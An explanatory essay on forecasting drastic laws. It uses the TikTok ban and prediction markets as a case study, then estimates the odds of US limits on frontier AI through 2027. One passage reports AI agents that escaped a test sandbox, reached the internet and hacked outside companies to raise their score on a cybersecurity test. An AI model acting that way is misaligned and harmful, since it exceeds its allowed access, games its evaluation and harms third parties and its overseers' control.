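The 6% comes from a Good Judgment Open question about the first bill, which died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023. The next year's 1% comes from Good Judgment Open's *When will new federal legislation enabling the executive branch to ban* (2023), which 93 people answered. On Metaculus, the 321 forecasters who answered *Will the US ban TikTok before 2024?* also ended at 1%. All three forecasts favored the correct outcome, as would a forecast of "no change" every time.

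Members of both parties introduced the new TikTok bill on March 5, 2024. A House committee approved it unanimously two days later, and President Biden then said he would sign it. The House passed it by 352 to 65 on March 13, but *House overwhelmingly votes to ban TikTok if its Chinese owner doesn’t sell* (Freking, 2024) described its prospects in the Senate as unclear. After the vote, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance that a bill would pass at about 72%, and forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar figure, according to the blog post *On the latest TikTok bill*.

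These were good forecasts, and much bolder than the press coverage. The two Senate figures, 43% within the month and 71% within the year, also imply that after a month of inaction the chance of action within the year should have fallen to (0.71 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or 49%. A forecaster who relied only on the passage of time would have been getting less confident in mid-April, about a week before the law passed.

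Two public developments then mattered much more than the delay. House leaders put the TikTok bill into a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that the Senate badly wanted, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, supported a version that gave TikTok's owner, ByteDance, more time to sell. *Congress puts TikTok divest-or-ban bill on fast track* (Dennis and Barinka, 2024) reported on April 20 that the bill could become law within days. Biden signed it on April 24 as part of what *The Final Countdown* (John and Sandy, 2024) describes as a sweeping foreign aid package.

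The crowds were slow to update at the end. Good Judgment Open's *When will new federal legislation enabling the executive branch to ban* (2024) closed at 79% on the day the bill was signed, probably because some people had made one forecast and never returned. Only 35 people took part, compared with 160 for a typical older question on the site. Metaculus' *Will the US Senate pass a bill that intends to ban* (2024) opened on April 23, the day the Senate voted, so its 99% forecast required little foresight.

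Polls would have misled forecasters about the TikTok ban. Pew Research Center found that public support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. Party leaders' positions were a better guide, though not in every case, since the TikTok bill passed despite Donald Trump's opposition. Trump had also opposed emergency powers to close the border, which senators had tried to attach to an earlier version of the aid package that included the TikTok bill. Those powers never passed, and Good Judgment Open's question *When will federal legislation granting new border emergency authority* closed in October 2024 with no law. A forecaster who had concluded from the border fight that a bill could not pass if Trump opposed it would have been wrong about TikTok a few weeks later.

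### A law that nobody enforced

The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. Early that month, traders on the two largest prediction markets thought a ban by May was very likely (Patrick, 2025, *Prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi expect 79-89% chance of US TikTok ban*).

The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17. TikTok shut itself down the next evening and came back within hours, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to punish the companies that kept it running. An executive order then delayed enforcement by 75 days, as Forrester's *TikTok Won’t Get Banned This Week* recounts. More extensions followed. In September 2025, 49 forecasters in Good Judgment Open's *Will ByteDance announce an agreement to sell TikTok* gave an 18% chance that ByteDance would announce a sale agreement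 by the 19th, and it didn't. A deal closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline, and left ByteDance with just under 20% of a new American joint venture.

Forecasters who predicted the 2024 TikTok law were right. People who said the government would never take TikTok away from its American users were also right in a sense, because they were thinking of enforcement rather than passage. The earlier Good Judgment Open questions avoided this confusion by specifying that the date a law took effect did not matter.

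### Why a market price isn't quite a probability

On a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to be careful. For new laws, though, there are several reasons to adjust the probability implied by the price.

Few people trade on whether laws will pass. Struct's *Congress passes bill banning TikTok by April 30* shows that 126 traders put a total of $167,000 into Polymarket's contract on the bill, while *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would post in one week. Trading on all subjects has since grown to billions of dollars a month, but *Mantic Monday* reports that sports make up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's. In a market with as few traders as the TikTok one, one person with strong opinions can move the price, and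 nobody may bother to correct it.

Traders bet most heavily on a TikTok ban after the law had passed. By late January 2025, they had bet almost $120 million on Polymarket on whether the app would be banned before May, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market’s call on TikTok closure in US*. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a particular cryptocurrency token. They decided that the answer was yes because a law banning TikTok had taken effect, whether or not anyone enforced it. Traders who had bet on no were furious because they could still open the app.

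The price on a loosely worded question combines a forecast of what will happen with a forecast of how the question will be resolved. In a hypothetical example, a trader sees a 30% chance that a ban takes effect and the government enforces it, a 50% chance that it takes effect without enforcement, and a 60% chance that the voters who resolve the question would count an unenforced ban as a ban. The contract is then worth 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60 cents, even though the trader thinks people will probably keep using the app.

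The platforms have become more careful, but disputes over how to settle bets continue. Struct's *Will TikTok be banned by March 31* gives the rules for a contract that ran from November 2025 to March 2026, under which a legally enforceable ban would count even if the government did not enforce it. But in December 2025 traders were arguing over a $59 million bet on whether Polymarket's own American platform had launched, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that the two platforms also handled bets on the same Super Bowl performance differently, as one settled them and the other in effect gave refunds.

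Low-priced contracts are also usually overpriced, which matters most for fringe policies. People enjoy betting on long shots more than betting against them. Suppose a ban is impossible this year and the contract trades at 3 cents. A trader can pay 97 cents for the other side and collect $1 in December, a return of about 3%, which a savings account might match. So traders have little reason to push the price to zero unless the platform pays interest on their money. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average.

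In October 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the president would sign the Clarity Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, at 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 60% of their stake on average, the true chance would be about 2%. That correction is rough because it comes from all kinds of contracts, not just those on laws. The 5% figure also can't be checked without the contract's deadline, which the post that publicized it left out.

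Final forecasts make forecasters look more accurate than they were over the life of a question. Metaculus' *Will the TikTok ban be in effect in the United States* (2025) finished at 99.9%, and the answer was yes. But the crowd's baseline score, which rates its forecasts over the whole life of the question, was −1.2, and a forecaster who said 50% throughout would have scored 0. The 99% at the close of Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale* is flattering in the same way. Forecasts made months before the vote are a better basis for judging a platform.

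### AI forecasters

AI systems might fix the problems of thin markets and lazy crowds, because a model can update its forecasts for thousands of bills every day. *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) described early attempts in which models such as GPT-4 could beat some unskilled people but not the simple average of a crowd.

AI models have quickly improved at forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which tests AI models and people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. After an adjustment for difficulty, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). If the institute's trend line held, the models would catch up around late 2026. Models released since October 2025 are far stronger, so it would not be surprising if they had already caught up.

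Even so, this is weak evidence of how well forecasters predict drastic laws. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices, so a forecaster could have a good average score while predicting "no change" for every strict bill. Researchers can't test models on old laws either, because a model trained on text from 2025 has already seen that Congress passed the TikTok law, which creates an extreme form of hindsight bias. They have to ask about future laws and wait for the outcomes. At three shifts per hundred proposals, they will need either a long wait or a very long list of proposals, though AI at least makes the long list practical.

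### Conditional forecasts and warning lists

A single probability is often of limited use to officials. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that a 20% chance of an event doesn't tell them whether their own decisions would change that probability. The report recommends conditional questions about what would follow from each possible decision.

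In Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, eleven forecasters gave a 1% chance of an AI treaty between the United States and China if the US government banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it didn't. They may only have thought that a country that bans TikTok probably already has poor relations with China, so their forecasts don't show that the ban itself made a treaty less likely.

The platform then annulled the 5% forecast because Congress passed the law. In the Manifold market copied in Mantic's *If the TikTok ban takes effect, will ByteDance divest it*, traders put 64% on ByteDance shutting the app down and 36% on a sale. The market closed without a result.

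It is hard to learn whether conditional forecasts work, because they can be scored only if their conditions are met. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a researcher needs about 200 questions to get 20 that can be scored. The evidence for conditional forecasts is mostly indirect. Green and Armstrong cite research showing that people judge better when they split a problem into parts, and a conditional forecast is one way to do that.

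A warning list is easier to test. Its author writes down in advance which public events would change the forecast, and by how much. For the TikTok bill, a list drawn up in January 2024 might have looked like this, with invented probabilities for a law by the end of the year:

| If this happens | Raise the forecast to | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | |
| A House committee approves a bill with both parties in favor | 20% | March 7 |
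| The president promises to sign it | 30% | March 8 |
| The House passes it by more than two to one | 60% | March 13 |
| The Senate committee chair agrees, or leaders attach it to a bill that must pass | 90% | April 17 |

A good list of events that should change a forecast is easy to write after the law has passed. A list written beforehand would include events that never end up happening, and some that should lower the forecast, such as several months without a Senate hearing. Its numbers would also need to be based on likelihood ratios, and nobody has reliable ones yet.

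The Inevitable Policy Response has kept something like a warning list since 2022. Every quarter, it uses AI to search the news for new climate policies in 21 countries and sorts them by whether they are faster or slower than it forecast. The project could therefore report, before its deadline passed, that the expected acceleration had not come in 2024. No one seems to have run a controlled test of whether such lists help forecasters do better. The test would be fairly easy to run, since half the volunteers in a tournament could write a list before they began.

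## Controls on advanced AI as an undecided case

Forecasters can write such a list for advanced AI before anyone knows the outcome. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed bills to license the most capable AI models, to cap how fast they improve, and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. None of these bills is law.

### From the pause letter to the 99–1 vote

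In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. About 30,000 people signed, but no government imposed one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

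Licensing got further than a pause. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advocated licenses for powerful models at the time. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system. The next month President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

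The nearest thing to a strict control was California's SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing very expensive models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller dangerous ones. State legislators then turned to milder rules. Bills in California, New York and Michigan emphasized transparency over liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the California and New York bills became law by the end of 2025. These laws require large developers to publish how they manage serious risks, but they don't ban, cap, pause or license anything.

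Congress meanwhile nearly stopped states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee, worried that this broke the rules for budget bills, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money instead. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted for removal once defeat was certain, so the count overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium before then. The vote also did not commit any senator to supporting federal limits on AI.

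### What changed in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that people had overlooked for nearly two decades in widely used software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials to this announcement. The officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and trying to override state safety laws.

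The shift was uneven. Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models, the most capable ones, on May 21, but pulled it over fears for American competitiveness. He signed a similar order on June 2, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order asks developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that officials had considered 90 days and that the final text rules out mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for these models and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for lacking any outside check.

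In practice the administration went well beyond a voluntary review. Anthropic had to suspend two new models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Like the first lockdowns, these restrictions were costly and needed no new law. A forecaster who predicted in January 2026 that Congress would pass no limit that year was very probably right, but would have been wrong to conclude that companies could release models without restriction.

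On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Two days later, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the bill as part of a broader framework. Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a discussion draft seven weeks earlier, so the breach can't explain the bill, though it probably drew more attention to it.

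On July 28 about 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requested American support for an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The researcher John Schulman signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Establishing common knowledge is how people correct pluralistic ignorance. The letter was not entirely spontaneous, however, because OpenAI helped shape its language, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

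In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Eleven milder AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On November 3 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January.

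### The bills on the table

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Federal rules would override some new state laws | Three |
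| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards; stronger state laws survive | None formally |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | One |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. This had been a way to attract Republicans and companies that dislike having different rules in each state. Dropping it made the revised bill more acceptable to people who want strict state laws, but Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Trahan says the two are still talking.

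The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It would let the government's AI testing center require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, so even if it became law in early 2027, they would not take effect until the second half of 2028.

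By the definitions used for the earlier episodes, licensing is now on the official agenda, because the administration already restricts releases in practice and members of both parties have written bills. A ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate's health and labor committee, which would technically move the ban out of the fringe. But the change would matter less than it appears to, because that committee has little authority over frontier AI.

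All the bills expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the new versions may differ.

### Which signals are present

Many drafted texts for controlling advanced AI exist. Besides the bills, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Drafted texts alone should not raise the forecast much, since the failed emissions cap and the failed gun rules also had them.

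OpenAI itself publicly connected the July breach with AI, so Anton Leicht's worry that people might not connect a harm with AI didn't apply. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes, but he fears that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the breach was a shock more like the discovery of the ozone hole, which frightened people about what might come next, than like Chernobyl.

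Polls show high concern and broad support for rules. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll from October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But "guardrails" is a vague term, and the Quinnipiac question didn't include any drawbacks. Support also had little room to rise even before 2026, since Gallup had found in 2025 that 97% wanted AI safety to be subject to rules.

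None of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over AI. Suppose 70% of voters favor a strict limit and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of supporters would switch candidates over it, compared with 10% of opponents. A candidate who backs the limit would then gain 1.4% of all voters and lose 3%. Sanders says AI became a major campaign issue all over the country in the midterms, but that describes what candidates talked about. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to a post-election analysis by the newsletter Transformer. The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2013 background check amendment failed with about 90% public support.

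Adoption elsewhere is also weaker than headlines suggest. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it doesn't cap or pause development. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering oversight, disclosure and independent checks. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

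China's planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These signs that Chinese officials take the danger seriously weaken the argument that China would never accept limits, but China has not capped AI development. The most concrete joint step is a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. Like the notification convention that followed Chernobyl, it requires little of the governments.

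### Do the companies mean it?

Company leaders are now asking for limits on their own products, which invites comparison with DuPont's reversal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block dangerous training or releases. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model with much greater capabilities to improve the next generation.

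The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, which then help to build even better ones. Amodei would not go as far as a pause, and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has estimated what such measures would do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

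| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland expects the six-week training delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company continues. He supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher, comparing the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

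From the other side, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than for others. A large company can spread the cost of auditors and evaluators over far more revenue than a small one can. But a waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because rivals could catch up while its best model goes unused. Anthropic is among the leaders, so a waiting period would probably put it at some disadvantage.

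Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, but the rise doesn't settle the matter. Investors may have thought that the law would help Anthropic, that it would never pass, or that a cautious company is a safer investment. The shares had also been volatile since the company went public eleven days earlier, so one morning's rise is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

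AI companies most closely resemble DuPont in 1986 rather than in 1988. DuPont accepted a limit on growth but rejected immediate cuts, and it feared that Washington would otherwise act alone. AI companies face a similar threat from state laws, the Sanders-Casar bill and an administration that has already held back their models with few published rules. They could well prefer a known process. But DuPont also had the prospect of a profitable substitute, and AI companies have nothing comparable to sell in place of more capable models.

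The AI industry is also less united than the American CFC producers were. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the legislative plan. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023 but opposed SB 1047 a year later, so a forecaster who had treated its earlier statements as a defection would have raised a false alarm.

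Support for a specific bill would be better evidence than support for pacing in general. By that standard, Anthropic has partly split from the rest of the industry, because it has named the powers it wants the government to have and other companies mostly have not.

### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers show what the first one gains:

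| First company | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would make slowing the better choice in either case, so companies can sincerely ask for a law while doing little on their own.

The same reasoning explains the strongest objection to an American law. Congress can penalize American companies but not Chinese ones. If officials see China as the rival in the table, a domestic limit looks like choosing to slow down while China races. Amodei answers that the United States should slow down somewhat, keep its export controls on chips and seek coordination with China. Lifland doubts that the American lead is long enough to make AI safe without an international deal. The rivalry therefore counts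 against a unilateral limit but gives people a reason to want a treaty.

Like the rivalry, the economic stakes work against strict controls. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a rule that frightened investors would hurt many voters' savings as well as the companies. The industry also spends heavily on elections. Transformer's post-election analysis found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms while pro-safety groups did well, which may make legislators less afraid of the industry's groups. But Hashim and colleagues expect AI campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed 2026 levels.

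The Sanders-Casar ban would outlaw superintelligence and also systems with listed "precursor" traits. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that this would criminalize AI that people already use. A broad definition makes evasion harder, but it also gives every company and many users a reason to oppose the bill. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban is probably the more important version to follow, because it overlaps with the SAFE AI Act and with what Amodei says he wants.

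### A president who keeps moving

Trump's support could settle the question, and his position has changed repeatedly. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On September 29 he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which soon told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

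In early November Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States well placed against China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A forecaster who updated on each statement would have raised and lowered the odds several times in ten weeks. The administration's actions probably deserve more weight. It has restricted individual models and set voluntary standards, but it has supported no law that would bind its own future decisions.

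The accord is a useful test because it now has deadlines. On December 3 the task force and the companies set dates for four goals in the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls "nonbinding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines, Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. When the companies signed, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

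Members of the new Congress want heavier regulation than Trump does, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push them towards lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Congress overrode one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, the one on the annual defense bill, so supporters of an AI limit might try to include it in a future defense bill.

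### Scoring the predictions

Many claims about the chances of AI laws can't be scored because they lack a date or a number. Amodei's "infeasible" has neither, and the January 2026 version of EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* rates the political feasibility of a pause at 15–25% but gives no deadline. If a reader took that as a 20% chance of a legally required pause by the end of 2026, and none came, the Brier score would be 0.04. A 0% forecast would score a perfect 0, as "no change" forecasts usually do.

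Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an AI treaty between the US and China at 1% if the TikTok law passed. They have also been right so far, but for the same reason, this shows little skill.

The vetoed California bill, SB 1047, is a harder test. Newsom had vetoed about 15% of the bills that reached him in 2023, so a forecaster who used only that base rate would have given SB 1047 an 85% chance of becoming law in September 2024. That forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Public opposition from OpenAI and several prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, was a warning sign. Because Newsom could still veto the bill, a forecaster needed to consider what he wanted.

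The opposite mistake was easy to make in 2025. Someone who concluded from the veto of SB 1047 that states could not regulate frontier AI would have failed to predict the milder laws that California and New York passed within 15 months of it. The speed of change has also surprised people. Two days before the FRONTIER Act appeared, one blogger was only hoping that Congress would hurry, and didn't expect it to act so soon (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

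Current predictions are mostly about what Congress will take up. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. The first prediction will be easy to check by the summer of 2027, but the second needs a numerical probability before it can be checked.

### Odds for 2027

The record since the pause letter gives a starting estimate for 2027. Congress enacted no limit on frontier AI in 2023, 2024 or 2025, and is very unlikely to enact one in the last weeks of 2026. If 2026 is counted as a fourth year without a limit, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%, that Congress will enact one in 2027. With only four years of data, that figure depends more on the rule than on the evidence.

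The alternative is to split the question. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both houses pass a bill in 2027 that lets the government block, cap or pause frontier models, and a 40% chance that such a bill then becomes law, with Trump's signature or over his veto. The 40% allows for the fact that a bill able to win 60 votes in the Senate would already have Republican support. The total is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%. Milder controls are more likely, and a ban is much less so:

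| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| The administration makes at least one company delay or withdraw a model | 60% |
| Congress enacts mandatory testing, audits or incident reports for frontier models | 25% |
| Congress enacts a power to block, cap or pause them | 12% |
| Congress bans superintelligence | 1% |

These figures are judgments, and a reasonable person could double or halve most of them. They show how two people can expect the same events and still disagree about whether "AI regulation is coming". The first figure is high because the administration has already done it twice.

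A warning list for the 12% might look like this:

| If this happens | Move the forecast to about |
|---|---|
| Party leaders attach a blocking power to a bill that must pass, such as the defense bill | 50% |
| Trump says he would sign a bill with a blocking power | 45% |
| An AI system causes deaths or very large losses, and its developer confirms it | 25% |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta endorse the text of one of the strict bills | 20% |
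| Obernolte or another senior Republican joins one | 18% |
| No committee has voted on one by the end of July 2027 | 5% |
| Congress passes a transparency law that overrides stricter state rules | 4% |
| Trump vetoes a strict bill and Congress fails to override him | 2% |

These numbers are judgments too, and several of the events would tend to come together, so a forecaster shouldn't add up their effects.

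Some events would be ambiguous evidence about whether a law will pass. If the companies miss the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors, advocates of a law would have better evidence that voluntary promises fail, but if the White House then does nothing, a signature would look less likely. If the companies meet the deadline, legislators may decide that a law is unnecessary, or that it would now cost the industry little. The White House might also turn the accord into a binding rule by itself. That would be a real limit on the companies, but it would not fulfill the 12% forecast, which is about Congress.
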